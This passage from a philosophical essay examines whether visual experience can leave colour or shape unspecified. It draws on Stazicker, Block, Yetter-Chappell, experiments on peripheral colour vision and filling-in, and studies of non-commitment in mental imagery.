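This limit also weakens a common reason for believing in Determinacy. A series of patches could start with one that looks as circular as anything ever does and end with one that is visibly not a circle, with no visible difference between neighbours. The apparent shape must change somewhere, but you can't tell where. So you can't tell whether the first patch looks exactly circular or only looks as if its shape falls within a narrow range of near-circles. Stazicker concludes that introspection is neutral about whether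 we experience exact shapes.

This helps Yetter-Chappell only a little, because she begins from how colours at the edge of vision seem. Stazicker's limit applies to very small differences, and people could miss those and still be right that a whole hue is missing. But introspection alone is not enough to support a report of seeing no exact shade.

### Why colour is harder

Benj Hellie offered a similar solution for colour in 2005. You see three samples, and you can tell the first from the third but neither from the second. Hellie argued that each experience places the sample's colour in a region of colour space rather than at a point, and that the regions overlap when you can't tell the colours apart. He thought noise in the visual system caused this imprecision, and that we experience the noise as a faint flicker, like the snow on a badly tuned television.

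Stazicker drew on this account but disagrees with part of it. Hellie holds that experience represents an exact colour inexactly, much as the phrase "the winning number, somewhere between 10 and 20" refers to one exact number, whereas Stazicker holds that the property present in experience is itself a range. Hellie also denied that his account limits introspection, because he thought we could notice a difference in the flicker even between samples we can't tell apart. Stazicker replies that two experiences might flicker differently while specifying the same region of colour, so noticing a difference in the flicker is not the same as noticing a difference in the colours.

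Stazicker doubts that his argument from sensitivity works for colour. Our visual responses don't track the exact make-up of light, but that leaves open whether they track exact colours. Some philosophers think a surface's colour is its disposition to cause a certain experience in normal people in normal conditions. On that view, no colour is too exact for human vision because human responses determine which colours there are, though they don't determine how long a line is.

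The argument is stronger if colours are ways of reflecting light, since we can't see many of the differences between those. But infinitely many mixtures of light look identical to us, and it's hard to see how the differences between them fit on the scales of hue, saturation and brightness. A defender of this view could replace those scales with physical ones, or count many ways of reflecting light as a single colour. Stazicker thinks either choice might allow the argument to succeed, but both are controversial.

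His doubt applies less strongly to poor viewing conditions. If the responses of normal people in normal conditions determine the exact colours, a less discriminating response could still fail to track them. Such responses might occur at the edge of the visual field or in another species. Sparse colour experience may therefore be easier to defend in these cases than in the centre of human vision.

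### Letters seen only as letters

An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 raises the possibility that experience could be much sparser. Sperling briefly showed people a grid of letters, such as three rows of four. They said they had seen all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only three or four. When he instead played a tone after the letters had disappeared, to indicate which row to report, people could name three or four letters from whichever row he chose. They couldn't have known which row it would be, so they must have retained information about nearly the whole grid.

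*Solely Generic Phenomenology* (Block 2015) also describes a later version from Victor Lamme's laboratory in Amsterdam. People saw an array of, say, eight rectangles, then a dark screen for up to four seconds, then a second array in which one rectangle might have turned. A line pointed to one position, and they had to say whether the rectangle there had changed. They could keep track of about four rectangles when the line appeared only with the second array, and up to seven when it appeared during the dark interval.

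Block concludes that we experience more than we can think about or report, a view known as overflow. He thinks people experience the specific shapes of nearly all the letters, and that the limit of three or four comes from working memory.

Rick Grush and others reply that the experience may be generic. Before the tone, people may experience most of the letters only as letters, not as an A or an F. They would register the specific shapes unconsciously, and the tone would bring one row of them into consciousness. People would still truthfully say they had seen all the letters. In his dissertation, Stazicker similarly criticises Block for underestimating how indeterminate visual experience is.

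Both sides agree that the visual system retains the specific shapes. They disagree about whether the shapes are conscious before the tone, and the cue's success is compatible with either answer. Block cites a 2014 experiment by Bronfman and colleagues, who found that people had specific information about the rows they were not asked to report and used three tests of whether that information was conscious. This is the right kind of evidence, although a defender of generic experience can ask whether each test detects consciousness or only information available for use.

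Block doesn't deny that generic experience is possible. He thinks it plausible, though not certain, that a person might see a distant object as red without seeing it as any specific shade. He also rejects the idea that mental pictures must have all the detail of a photograph, since an impressionist can paint a hand in broad strokes without showing how many fingers it has. (Yetter-Chappell would call this representational sparseness, because the strokes themselves have exact shapes.)

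Block doubts that anyone could experience a long rectangle without experiencing roughly which way it is turned. His reasons are partly introspective, but he also mentions an informal finding about mental imagery from the psychologist Stephen Kosslyn. Kosslyn asked people to imagine leaving a house, going through a gate and walking to the corner, then asked which way they had turned at the gate. They didn't say they had turned in no particular direction. Block admits that they might have made up the answer when Kosslyn asked.

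Even if Grush is right about the letters, his view may not support Yetter-Chappell's argument. Letter shapes don't form a continuous range the way reds do, so "some letter or other" looks more like a list than a region. A person might also experience a jumble of definite strokes and take it to be a letter, in which case the experience would specify exact lines without specifying a particular letter.

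### Whether experience keeps pace with representation

Stazicker infers what experience is like from what the visual system can respond to, and Yetter-Chappell makes a similar inference from how little colour detail the brain preserves. These inferences would be undermined if an experience could be more or less precise than the representation behind it. Block argues that this happens, and he uses the point against the representationalism that Tye defends.

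His main example uses striped patches arranged around a plus sign. A patch's contrast is the difference in brightness between its lightest and darkest parts, divided by the sum of the two brightnesses, so a patch with brightnesses of 65 and 35 has a contrast of 30%. The patch above the plus sign has a contrast of 30%, and the one to the right has 10%. When you look at the plus sign, the two patches look about equal in contrast, because human vision is less sensitive above where you are looking than to either side. They look clearly different when you look directly at each in turn.

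Block assumes that both sideways glimpses are accurate, since otherwise most perception would be illusory. If the patches also look the same, a representationalist must say that each experience represents a range of contrasts that includes both patches, at least 10% to 30%. According to Block's phenomenal precision principle, if two things look the same in peripheral vision but clearly different when you look straight at them, the direct experience feels more precise. A representationalist must therefore say that the direct experience also represents contrast more precisely.

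But an experiment by Robert Hess and David Field suggests otherwise. They showed people three patches at a time and asked whether the middle one differed from the others in position or in contrast. Errors about position grew 14-fold from the centre of vision to the periphery, while errors about contrast did not significantly increase. So Block argues that our experience of contrast becomes less precise towards the edge of vision, while our representation of it apparently does not.

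Block concedes a lot to sparse experience here, because his argument requires experiences to differ in how precise they feel. His example is an object that looks crimson close up but at a distance looks red without looking any particular shade of red.

Fink takes up the concession in *Phenomenal Precision and Some Possible Pitfalls*, explaining precision in terms of the range of stimuli that one experience covers. For example, people can't distinguish the pain caused by heat of 480 millicalories per second per square centimetre from the pain caused by 640, but they can distinguish it from the pain caused by 660. This account runs into trouble when an experience has both a general and a specific character. Suppose you see a patch as an exact shade, which Fink names cayenne66, and also as red. If every colour experience has an exact shade, then all colour experiences are equally precise when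 measured by that shade. The same is true if we measure them by their most general character, such as being an experience of something. Fink concludes that the notion of precision is trivial unless people can have purely generic experiences, such as an experience of red with no exact shade. But Block's opponents use purely generic experience to explain Sperling's results.

Block replies that one experience can have several precisions, one for each property it presents. Your experience of a face might be precise about its colours but imprecise about how fearful it looks. He also denies that seeing the shade cayenne66 automatically involves seeing red, just as seeing a mouse doesn't involve seeing it as a vertebrate. Which general properties we see is a question for experiments. He says he can accept generic experience because his argument for overflow requires only that the experiences in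 Sperling's and Lamme's experiments were specific. This seems a fair answer to the charge of triviality. It also means Block and his critics now agree that generic experience is possible, but disagree about when it occurs.

The phenomenal precision principle has fared less well. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* raises a simple objection, which some of Block's figures help to illustrate. Suppose that every experience represents a range of contrast 20 percentage points wide. In peripheral vision, both patches might be represented as 10% to 30%. When you look straight at them, one might be represented as 0% to 20% and the other as 20% to 40%. The patches would look the same in the first case and different in the second, although the ranges had not narrowed and so no experience had become more precise. Block also relies on the introspective impression that contrast feels less precise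 in peripheral vision, but the paper points out that we may be confusing contrast with aspects of colour that we do represent less precisely there.

If this objection succeeds, Block hasn't shown that experience and representation can vary independently, and his argument doesn't defeat the inference from coarse processing to sparse experience. But the ranges in the example are very wide. A representationalist who accepts them has to either explain why a patch seen straight on looks so crisp or deny that it looks as exact as we suppose.

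Block has a second argument, based on attention. In an experiment by Marisa Carrasco, Sam Ling and Sarah Read, people kept their eyes on a central point while a brief cue drew their attention to one of two patches. An attended patch of 22% contrast looked the same as an unattended patch of 28%. Stazicker explains such effects with ranges. A patch of 25% contrast is within both the range 23–26% and the range 25–28%, so it could look the first way without attention and the second way with it, and neither look would be an illusion. Block objected in 2010 that the patches don't look imprecise. *Against Block on Attention and Mental Paint* replies that everyone faces this problem, whether or not representation settles how an experience feels. If attention changes the contrast that an experience represents, the experience represents either an exact contrast, which is sometimes wrong, or a range.

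Jung, in *Beyond Veridicality* (2026), tries to avoid both options by loosening the connection between what an experience represents and whether it is accurate. Jung holds that attention selects things for us to act on, and that what an experience represents depends partly on this role. An experience could then represent an attended patch as having more contrast without counting as an illusion. This would protect representationalism, but it would also remove one of Stazicker's reasons for believing in ranges. He introduced them partly so that changing appearances could all be accurate. If accuracy is not the only thing that fixes what an experience represents, the experience might represent an exact contrast instead of a range.

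## Colour at the edge of the visual field

Stazicker's doubts about colour are weakest for poor viewing conditions, and Yetter-Chappell's main human example involves such conditions. She keeps her eyes on a point straight ahead and attends to a lavender water bottle off to one side. The bottle looks coloured to her, and it looks light and not red, but she can't be more specific. It doesn't seem lavender, blue or grey.

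She compares this with seeing the bottle in very dim light, where it looks grey and she only knows that it has some other colour. The experience in the dim room has all its details, though she doesn't trust them. At the edge of sight, the bottle actually looks coloured, so she isn't just adding a belief about colour to a grey patch.

If Yetter-Chappell is right, most of us are mistaken in thinking we see exact colours everywhere. She attributes this mistake to how we check. She looks at the magnolia in her garden and finds an exact green, then at the deck and finds an exact brown. But her eyes turn towards whatever she is checking, so she only inspects the centre of her vision.

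### From a sparse signal to a sparse experience

An experience might seem sparse without being sparse. Philosophers disagree about whether we can be wrong about our own experiences in the way that we can mistake a raccoon for a cat at night. Yetter-Chappell tries to avoid taking sides by adding evidence from physiology. Her argument goes roughly like this:

1. When we hold our eyes still and attend to something at the edge of sight, it seems coloured but no particular colour.
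2. The eye takes in less colour information from the edge than from the centre, and the brain preserves less of what it gets.
3. A sparse experience would explain why the colour seems sparse, and it is what we would expect from so poor a signal.
4. The alternative is that the brain adds an exact colour which the person then can't detect, and we have no reason to suppose this.
5. So the experience is probably sparse.

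The second step relies on three facts about the visual system. First, cones, the light-sensitive cells that make colour vision possible, are most densely packed in the fovea, the small central region of the retina that we point at whatever we look at. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026), a review of the research, reports that their density drops more than tenfold within a few tens of degrees. (A centimetre at arm's length spans about one degree.) Second, the ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, pool light from larger areas towards the edge, and fewer of them compare one colour with another. Third, a degree at the centre of vision gets far more of the visual cortex than a degree at the edge, an effect called cortical magnification.

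Away from the centre of vision, people lose more detail in colour than in light and dark. *Resolution limit of the eye* reports that between the centre and 10° out, the finest detail people can see becomes 2.3 times coarser for black and white patterns, 4.9 times coarser for red and green ones, and 4.8 times coarser for yellow and violet ones.

But the edge of the retina still has many cones. Tyler (2015), in *Peripheral Color Demo*, points out that the central 5° contains only about 50,000 of the eye's 5 million cones, or 1%. Beyond about 10°, the density is still around 5,000 cones per square millimetre, and he estimates that they cover about a third of the light-catching area.

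There is also a gap between steps 2 and 5, because most of these figures concern spatial detail. *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (Broderick, Rufo and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis that the visual system averages each feature over space, and over larger areas further out. An average is still an exact value. If part of the retina pools light from the lavender bottle with light from a brown shelf behind it, the result might be a dull mauve, which is as exact a colour as lavender. Pooling alone would therefore give us a mosaic with larger tiles, each of which could have a definite colour, whereas Yetter-Chappell needs tiles that have a colour but no exact one.

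Noise would help her more. If the bottle's signal varied slightly from moment to moment, the visual system might be unable to tell lavender from neighbouring colours, however large the bottle was. There is some evidence of this. In *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani asked people to adjust the colours of objects until they looked grey, and Beatson and colleagues report that the settings varied more when the objects were 10° from the centre. This is closer to what step 2 should be, although a noisy signal could also produce an experience of one exact colour after another.

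Colour sensitivity also declines unevenly. *Peripheral Color* (2026), a developer's blog post, cites measurements by Bowers and colleagues from 2025 in which sensitivity at 15° was about 79% of its central value for blue and yellow but only 29% for red and green. So if a weak signal makes the experience sparse, we would expect people to be much less sure how reddish or greenish a thing is than how bluish it is. Yetter-Chappell's report doesn't fit this prediction well, since she is confident that the bottle isn't red but can't say that it is blue. Lavender is a pale colour, though, and she doesn't say how far to the side the bottle was.

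### The one-eyed aliens

Yetter-Chappell defends her inference with a thought experiment about the blind spot, where the optic nerve attaches to the retina and there are no light-sensitive cells. When we close one eye, the other gets no information from the matching patch of the scene, but we don't experience a hole. The brain fills the gap with its own content, so we can't infer what we experience from the physiology of the eye alone.

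She then imagines that we meet one-eyed aliens whose eyes also have a blind spot, but who say they experience a gap exactly where the nerve attaches. One hypothesis is that their experience has a hole in it. Another is that their brains fill the hole, as ours do, but for some reason the aliens can't tell. The second is possible, but it would be strange to believe it without further evidence. She concludes that when how an experience seems matches the physiology, we should assume the experience is as it seems.

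The rule is sensible for the aliens, but human colour vision differs from their case in two ways. First, the aliens' eyes send no signal from the blind spot, whereas ours send plenty of colour information from the edge of the visual field. Second, the aliens agree about how things seem to them, but human reports conflict. People usually report rich colour across the whole scene, and the report that matches the physiology comes from a philosopher who attended carefully to a bottle. Careful attention may be the better guide, but we would need a reason to trust it over the ordinary impression.

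The rival explanations are also less contrived in our case. Psychologists know of several ways that human brains add colour to what the eyes supply, and several ways that people fail to report what they see, whereas nobody has an independent reason to think that the aliens have experiences they can't detect.

### Missing colour that nobody notices

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, tested the ordinary impression that we see rich colour. They had 160 people look around filmed scenes, such as a symphony rehearsal, in virtual reality headsets that tracked their eyes. Each person saw five 20-second scenes. The last stayed in full colour for seven seconds, then lost its colour over the next five seconds everywhere except around the point where the person was looking. This coloured region moved with the person's eyes, and the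 edges stayed grey for the remaining eight seconds.

The size of this region differed across four groups of 40 people. Afterwards, the experimenters asked each person increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether they had noticed anything different about the colours.

| Distance from the centre of gaze at which all colour was gone | People who noticed nothing |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
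| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

A circle with a radius of 10° takes up less than 5% of the visual field, so almost a third of the first group failed to notice that nearly all the colour in view had gone. Only the central 4° of the circle kept its full colour, which then faded steadily towards the rim. The 83% is less dramatic than it sounds, because the headset's picture reached only about 45° to either side, so someone looking straight ahead would have failed to notice a fully grey band about 12° wide.

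In a second experiment, 20 people who already knew about the trick pressed a button whenever they saw colour disappear. On average, they detected the loss half the time when the coloured region had a radius of about 37.5°. Attention made a large difference. At the end of the first experiment, every participant could also see the grey edges once the experimenters pointed them out, and people were astonished to have missed them.

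These results count against the ordinary impression of rich colour, but unnoticed grey is not sparse colour, because grey is itself an exact colour, with no saturation and a definite brightness. Someone who experienced the edges of the scene as grey without noticing would still have had a fully specific experience. So would someone who experienced exact colours at first and exact greys later but missed the slow change between them. Cohen and colleagues accept that their method can't distinguish people who never saw the grey from people who saw it and forgot, or who saw it but couldn't access the experience when asked. They think it most likely that people never saw the grey, because forgetting such a striking change immediately would be surprising.

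The experiment also differs from the bottle case. Cohen and colleagues attribute the failures to attention, which in everyday vision stays close to where the eyes are pointing, and they deny that a shortage of cones could explain them. Yetter-Chappell, however, attends to her bottle and attributes its missing hue to the cones and the cortex. When Cohen's participants attended to the edge, as she does, they could tell colour from grey. This fits her remark that the bottle doesn't look grey, but it doesn't show whether they experienced an exact hue.

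Changing the hues at the edge of the visual field is a better test than removing them. Discover's *How Much Color Do We Really See?* describes an experiment by Cohen and Rubenstein that did both. The outer parts of some photographs turned grey, while others took on the wrong hues, such as a red swimming pool or blue trees. The wrong hues were as hard to spot as the grey. When people had to look for faces in the centre, 75% missed the distortion, and 40% missed it when they only had to say whether the scene was indoors or outdoors.

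If the edge of the scene had looked coloured but no particular colour, we would expect people to miss a change of hue more often than a loss of colour. A red pool is still coloured, so the wrong hue could pass unnoticed, but a grey pool lacks the colour that the experience was supposed to include. The equal failure rates are therefore slight evidence against sparse experience. They don't refute it, because a person busy with faces might overlook both kinds of change whatever their experience was like.

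Unnoticed colour can still affect what people do. *Color needs luminance for visual selection during scene search* cites earlier findings that a lack of colour at the edge of the visual field changes how people search a scene and how long they take to find things.

### Large patches keep their colour

Much of the evidence that colour vision is poor at the edge comes from small patches. To correct for this, Tyler made a picture of multicoloured disks that grow larger towards its rim, sized so that each would stimulate about a square centimetre of visual cortex. When viewers hold the picture close and look at its centre, the disks reach about 50° out, and he reports that the outer ones look at least as vivid as the central ones. A row of equal-sized disks fades towards the edge. Vividness isn't the same as having an exact hue, but the demonstration removes much of the reason to expect hue to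 be missing.

*Are Color Experiences the Same across the Visual Field?* tested this more directly, using large patches to compare how similar different colours look to one another in central vision and 60° out. It found the same relationships in both places. If purple and blue fell into one open range at the edge, they should look more alike there than in the centre, but they didn't. The paper treats this as a challenge to the widespread view that our colour experience at the edge is an illusion.

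Colour experience at the edge of the visual field could still be sparse despite this result. As Jeremy Goodman argued about contrast, two experiences can each cover a wide range and still differ, provided the ranges differ. Purple and blue might produce wide, overlapping ranges that are as far apart as the exact colours are in central vision, which would preserve all the similarities. But anyone who defends sparse experience this way can no longer cite poor discrimination as a sign of sparseness, and loses much of the support that physiology was meant to supply.

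Webster, Halen and colleagues (2010), in *Colour appearance and compensation in the near periphery*, asked people to choose pure hues, such as a yellow with no red or green in it, and mixed ones, such as orange, at the centre of vision and 8° away from it. A yellow pigment covers the central retina, so the light reaching the cones there has a different make-up from the light reaching the cones 8° out. The colours people chose in the two places were much more similar than they would be if this difference went uncorrected, so the visual system must compensate for it.

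How much colour the bottle loses at the edge of vision depends largely on how big it looks. A bottle 7 cm wide covers about 7° at arm's length but little more than 1° from three metres away. Tyler notes that in many studies the coloured patch stays the same size wherever it appears, and people get steadily worse at telling hues apart further out. Studies that enlarge the patch to compensate generally find little change. So Yetter-Chappell may well have lost some colour if her bottle was across the room, and probably lost much less if it was on her desk. Rozhkova, Belokopytov and colleagues (2022), in *A simple method for comparing peripheral and central color vision*, warn that we have too little information about colour at the edge, because most of it comes from small stimuli and a limited range of distances.

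### Four explanations

At least four accounts could explain why colour at the edge of the visual field seems rich to most people but thin to someone who inspects it. The accounts differ on what the person experiences, so they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the person experiences | What we should find |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse experience | A colour whose hue is open within some range | People who attend to the edge notice a loss of all colour but miss changes of hue within the range |
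| Filling-in | An exact colour that the brain has supplied | Mistakes lean towards the colours in central vision or the usual colour of the object |
| Inflation | Weak colour or none, which the person overrates | People are overconfident and report things that aren't there |
| Full experience, poorly reported | An exact colour based on the eye's own signal | People do well with large patches and tasks that don't rely on naming or memory |

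More than one of these may be true. For example, the brain could fill in the colour of a familiar fruit but leave the hue of an unfamiliar bottle unspecified.

### How the brain supplies detail

The uniformity illusion gives the most striking evidence for filling-in. In *The Uniformity Illusion*, Otten (2017) asked people to keep their eyes on the centre of a screen where the middle differed from the surroundings, for instance with circles in the middle and other shapes around them. After a few seconds the surroundings often seemed to match the middle, though the screen had not changed. Across five experiments on shape, tilt, brightness, shade and motion, people reported this on 83% of trials. It happened less often when the difference was large. With a blue centre, people reported the illusion on 96% of trials when the surroundings were slightly brighter and on 51% when they were clearly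 brighter.

In another experiment, mixed letters filled the surroundings, and people had to say what was there. They reported letters on 99% of trials when the middle was empty, but on only 19% when it contained Xs. On the remaining trials they reported Xs. Their average confidence fell from 3.3 to 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 4.

The illusion could still be a mistaken judgment rather than a change in experience, and Otten left the matter open. The brain might extend the central pattern outwards, or the differences at the edge might weaken until people assume everything matches. Beatson and colleagues describe two later experiments that support different conclusions. Staring at tilted lines normally makes the next line look tilted the other way. In 2018, Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues found that this after-effect followed the real tilt of the lines at the edge, even when the illusion had made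 people see a different tilt. So the illusion had apparently not changed the early stages of vision that register tilt.

In 2026, Otten and colleagues tested the illusion with colour and size. They waited until a person reported that the whole display looked uniform, then changed the centre to match what was really at the edge. The display was now uniform, and should have looked uniform if the illusion had stopped. Many people went on seeing the false colour or size at the edge, and it affected their attempts to reproduce what was there. This is good evidence that the brain had produced specific content, at least for colour and size, because merely failing to notice differences would not leave a particular false colour behind.

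Even so, the illusion probably doesn't explain much about the bottle. It usually takes seconds to develop, longer than the eyes normally rest in one place, although Beatson and colleagues mention a newer version that works after one second. A clear border between the middle and the surroundings also disrupts it. In an experiment with realistic pictures of objects, the brightness at the point where people looked affected how bright another part of the same object seemed, but not when they looked outside the object. The bottle is a separate object from whatever is straight ahead, so there may be nothing suitable to extend into it.

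Memory could instead supply the colour at the edge of the visual field. When Metzger and colleagues asked people to make a picture of a banana look grey, people tended to make it slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow that wasn't in the picture. The effect was stronger 10° from the centre of vision than at the centre. This result held in three experiments, though the first two had only twelve and five participants.

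They explain it with a model in which the brain combines the signal from the eye with a remembered colour and gives more weight to the more reliable of the two. Put grey at 0 and a banana's usual yellow at 100. If *s* is the value the eye registers and *m* the remembered one, and *v*ₛ and *v*ₘ measure how much each varies, the perceived value is

(*s*/*v*ₛ + *m*/*v*ₘ) ÷ (1/*v*ₛ + 1/*v*ₘ).

Suppose the banana is really grey, so *s* is 0 and *m* is 100. If *v*ₛ is 1 and *v*ₘ is 9, the perceived value is 10, a faint yellow. If the signal is noisier at the edge and *v*ₛ rises to 3, the perceived value rises to 25. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

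The result is a single average value, so on this model a noisy signal can still produce an exact colour. But the same calculation gives a spread around that value, which is wider at the edge of the visual field. The experience might be sparse if it reflected the whole spread, but it would be exact if it reflected only the average. The model fits people's settings equally well in both cases.

It does suggest why a bottle might be a special case. Bananas are yellow, but bottles come in any colour, so memory is less useful for filling in a bottle's colour unless you know the particular bottle. If filling-in from memory gives things at the edge their definite colours, a banana there should look more definitely yellow than an unfamiliar bottle of the same size and shade. Yetter-Chappell could accept this because she needs only one example of a sparse experience, though she would have to give up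 any claim that colour at the edge is always sparse.

### Whether people overrate what they see

Inflation is the idea that people take their experience to be richer than it is. *Inflation versus filling-in* (Odegaard, Chang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes it from filling-in because inflation adds nothing to what the person perceives. The content may be weak or missing, and the person misjudges it. In the paper's experiments, people were overconfident about details at the edge of the visual field and often reported things that weren't there. Knotts, Odegaard and colleagues (2019) argue that inflation can explain why vision seems so rich without supposing, as Block does, that we experience more than we can report.

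Beatson and colleagues object that some of this evidence doesn't compare the edge of the visual field with the centre. In one experiment, people judged the tilt of a striped patch at the edge, either alone or with other patches crowded around it. They were more confident in their wrong answers when the patch was crowded. This shows that crowding makes people overconfident, but they might be just as overconfident about things in central vision.

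Beatson's group compared the centre and edge of vision directly. People judged the tilt of one patch in the centre and another 30° out, then said which answer was more likely to be right. The experimenters adjusted the contrast so that people did equally well in both places. People trusted their central answers more, which is the opposite of what inflation predicts. But when the task was to tell whether a scene was a desert, a beach, a mountain or a forest, people trusted their answers at the edge more, though they again did equally well in both places. Confidence seems to depend on what each part of vision is good at. Inflation may still happen in some tasks, but it can't fully explain why the edge seems rich.

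In a talk in the Vision Sciences Society's *Color, Light and Materials* (2026), Choe, Bowers and Kwon described an experiment in which people with normal sight judged whether the edge of a picture looked blurrier than the centre. They judged an edge with about a sixth of the centre's resolution to be equally clear. When the experimenters blurred the centre too, the edge had to be even blurrier to match it, and this change happened immediately. So people who say that the edge looks as sharp as the centre may not mean that it contains as much detail.

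Memory for a place may also affect what people notice. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*, had twelve people study scenes in virtual reality. Later, six of them saw part of a studied scene just before turning their heads towards the next part, while the other six saw plain grey instead. In the final view, everything outside a central circle had lost its colour. Two people in the first group noticed, and nobody in the second group did.

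The researchers suggest that memory helps construct our impression of a colourful world. But if memory had simply filled in the missing colour, people given the reminder should have been less likely to notice it was gone. It seems more likely that the reminder gave them a definite expectation, which the grey violated. Each group had six people and the difference comes down to two people, so it would be unwise to conclude much from it.

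Inflation helps Yetter-Chappell by letting her say that the edge is sparse and that most people don't realise it. But weak or absent colour differs from colour with its hue left open, and inflation could also explain her own report. Perhaps she experiences no colour at all where the bottle is, and inflation produces her sense that it positively looks coloured. She uses a comparison with dim light to rule this out, but the comparison relies on the same introspection that inflation calls into question.

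### Whether the exact colour is there all along

On the remaining account, the bottle looks an exact colour to Yetter-Chappell, but she can't say which. We rarely need to name colours at the edge, and we normally turn our eyes to find out. Colours at the edge might be like the many notes that people with absolute pitch can tell apart but can't name. She could easily say which of two bottles was more purple even if she had trouble calling one lavender.

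*What is visible across the visual field?* (Haun, 2021) supports this account with a computer model of human vision. Haun gave the model the same losses that people have, including a steep decline in sensitivity to fine coloured patterns, and applied it to 100 colourful photographs. The model's representation of the scenes got coarser towards the edge but stayed about as colourful. So the well-known losses don't imply that the edge looks washed out. Haun says his results concern what is visible, which may not be what people consciously experience.

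The eyes of people with mild red-green colour blindness send a much weaker red-green signal than usual, so an inference like Yetter-Chappell's might lead us to expect equally weak colour experiences. Charkhtab Basim and colleagues tested 17 such people in work also presented at the Vision Sciences Society session. On tasks about how colours look, such as picking the best example of a hue, their results were much closer to normal than their sensitivity predicted. Their reaction times showed far less of this compensation. The brain can apparently produce strong colour appearances from a weak signal, so it is risky to infer a sparse experience from a sparse signal.

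The view that experience is full at the edge of the visual field also has difficulties. Full experience is hard to distinguish from an exact colour that nobody can detect, which Yetter-Chappell rightly finds suspicious in the case of the aliens. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* also reports evidence against the claim that people can register the variety of colours outside the focus of attention without doing worse at what they are attending to. The best evidence for exact colour at the edge comes from large patches, so it may not apply to small objects.

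### How much the bottle supports

The example gives modest support to sensory sparseness. A small object far to one side plausibly looks coloured within a wider range than it would if we looked straight at it. But the case depends mainly on Yetter-Chappell's introspection, and the physiology adds less than she thinks. Averaging over space makes colour coarse without removing the exact hue, and colour at the edge looks normal by most measures when the patches are large enough. Any sparseness here probably affects small or poorly lit things, not the whole edge of vision.

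That would still be enough for her general point, which requires only that some human experience leaves colour unspecified. Whether a narrow range would make much wider ranges possible is a separate question.

Colour matching could provide better evidence. In the method that Rozhkova and colleagues adapted for smartphones, a person finds the colour in central vision that looks the same as a patch at the edge. Metzger and colleagues, summarising earlier work, note that people often choose a paler colour or a slightly different hue. This suggests that things at the edge look a definite colour, though sometimes the wrong one. But people in such experiments have to choose something, and their best match may not be perfect. If Yetter-Chappell is right, people who could also answer "none of these" should sometimes reject every central patch, including the pale and greyish ones, because each looks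 too specific.

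## Mental images that leave things out

When asked to vividly picture someone coming into a room and knocking a ball off a table, most people picture some details, such as the ball's colour or the person's clothes, but never think about others. The psychologist Tomer Ullman, in *The Mind's Lazy Eye*, calls this "non-commitment".

If the ball you imagined had no colour at all, your image left out much more than Yetter-Chappell's experience of her water bottle, which at least looked light and not red. A weak signal from the eye can't explain the missing colour either, because you made the image without looking at a ball.

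### Whether a picture can leave things out

Philosophers and psychologists first used such gaps as evidence about what produces mental images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* warns that "mental image" can mean an experience that resembles seeing, a picture-like representation in the mind or brain that causes the experience, or any representation that causes it. The imagery debate, which began in earnest in the 1970s, was mainly about whether the representation behind the experience is like a picture or more like a description in sentences.

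J. M. Shorter pointed out in 1952 that we can imagine a purple cow without imagining any particular shade of purple. We can also describe a cow as purple without specifying the shade, but anyone who paints the cow has to pick one. Daniel Dennett made a similar point about the number of stripes on an imagined tiger. If pictures have to be specific in these ways and mental images don't, then mental images are not pictures. Berkeley and Hume assumed that mental images are like pictures, so they concluded instead that our images have exact detail.

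The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn developed the argument further. *Multidisciplinary Intersections on Artificial-Human Vividness* summarises his view that a picture always has a definite size, shape and arrangement, while a mental image can leave these unspecified. Pylyshyn also thought that a mental image can lose one whole object and keep everything around it, as a description would if someone deleted a noun, whereas a torn photograph loses whatever was in the torn area.

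Stephen Kosslyn, the best-known defender of the view that mental images are like pictures, answered that people also fail to count the stripes on real tigers. If you can be unsure about something right in front of you, being unsure about an imagined tiger doesn't show that the image is unlike a picture. This is a good reply about stripes and exact shades, but it is less convincing about the colour of a ball or a man's clothes, which anyone watching the real scene would easily see.

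Ned Block gave a more general reply in 1983, saying that the argument commits the "photographic fallacy" of treating every picture as a detailed photograph. A line drawing can show a man without showing what he is wearing. Even a photograph can leave out the colour of a ball, if it is in black and white.

Jean-Paul Sartre thought that someone could have a mental image of the Pantheon with no definite number of columns. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) discusses his example and finds the same quality in pictures made by programs such as DeepDream. The columns in such a picture might merge so that there is no right way to count them, even though every pixel has an exact colour.

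Block's reply is convincing, but it doesn't help Yetter-Chappell, who needs the experience itself to lack the detail, whatever kind of representation causes it. If your image of the ball is like a black-and-white photograph, its greys are exact and it is sparse only in what it represents. Pylyshyn's view wouldn't help her either, even if it were right, because everyone already agrees that descriptions can leave things out.

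The two sides have since moved closer together. According to Discover's *Why your imagination may be leaving out crucial details*, Kosslyn and Joel Pearson argued in 2015 that people represent information in several ways and switch between them. The neuroscientist Nadine Dijkstra told the magazine that imagery is sometimes like language and sometimes like pictures. If so, the same person might have a detailed image of one scene and only a description of another.

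### Asking people what they pictured

The debate went on for decades with little data on how much people's images leave out. Bigelow, McCoy and Ullman (2023), in *Non-commitment in mental imagery*, collected some in five studies with more than 1,800 people. In the first, people imagined the ball scene and then answered yes or no when asked whether each of nine properties, such as the size of the ball, the shape of the table and the person's height, was part of their mental image. According to Scientific American's *Images in the Mind's Eye Are Quick Sketches*, 78% answered no for at least two of the nine.

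People usually pictured the ball's size and the table's shape but often left out the person's height and hair colour. The person's clothes are a better example of non-commitment than the ball's colour, which has become the standard one. About 80% of people said the clothes were not part of their image when given that option, while Discover reports that a strong majority did picture the ball's colour.

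The second study used four other scenes, including one in which a person walks down a supermarket aisle and puts a piece of fruit in a bag. Nearly everyone had pictured the size of the fruit, or where a person was in relation to an animal. Very few had pictured the person's age, build or clothes.

Some people may have answered no because they had forgotten the detail, so the third study added "I don't know", "I don't remember" and "Other" as possible answers. People chose these only about 4% of the time, and otherwise answered much as before. This makes ordinary forgetting an unlikely explanation, although someone who had completely forgotten picturing a green shirt might not realise there was anything to remember.

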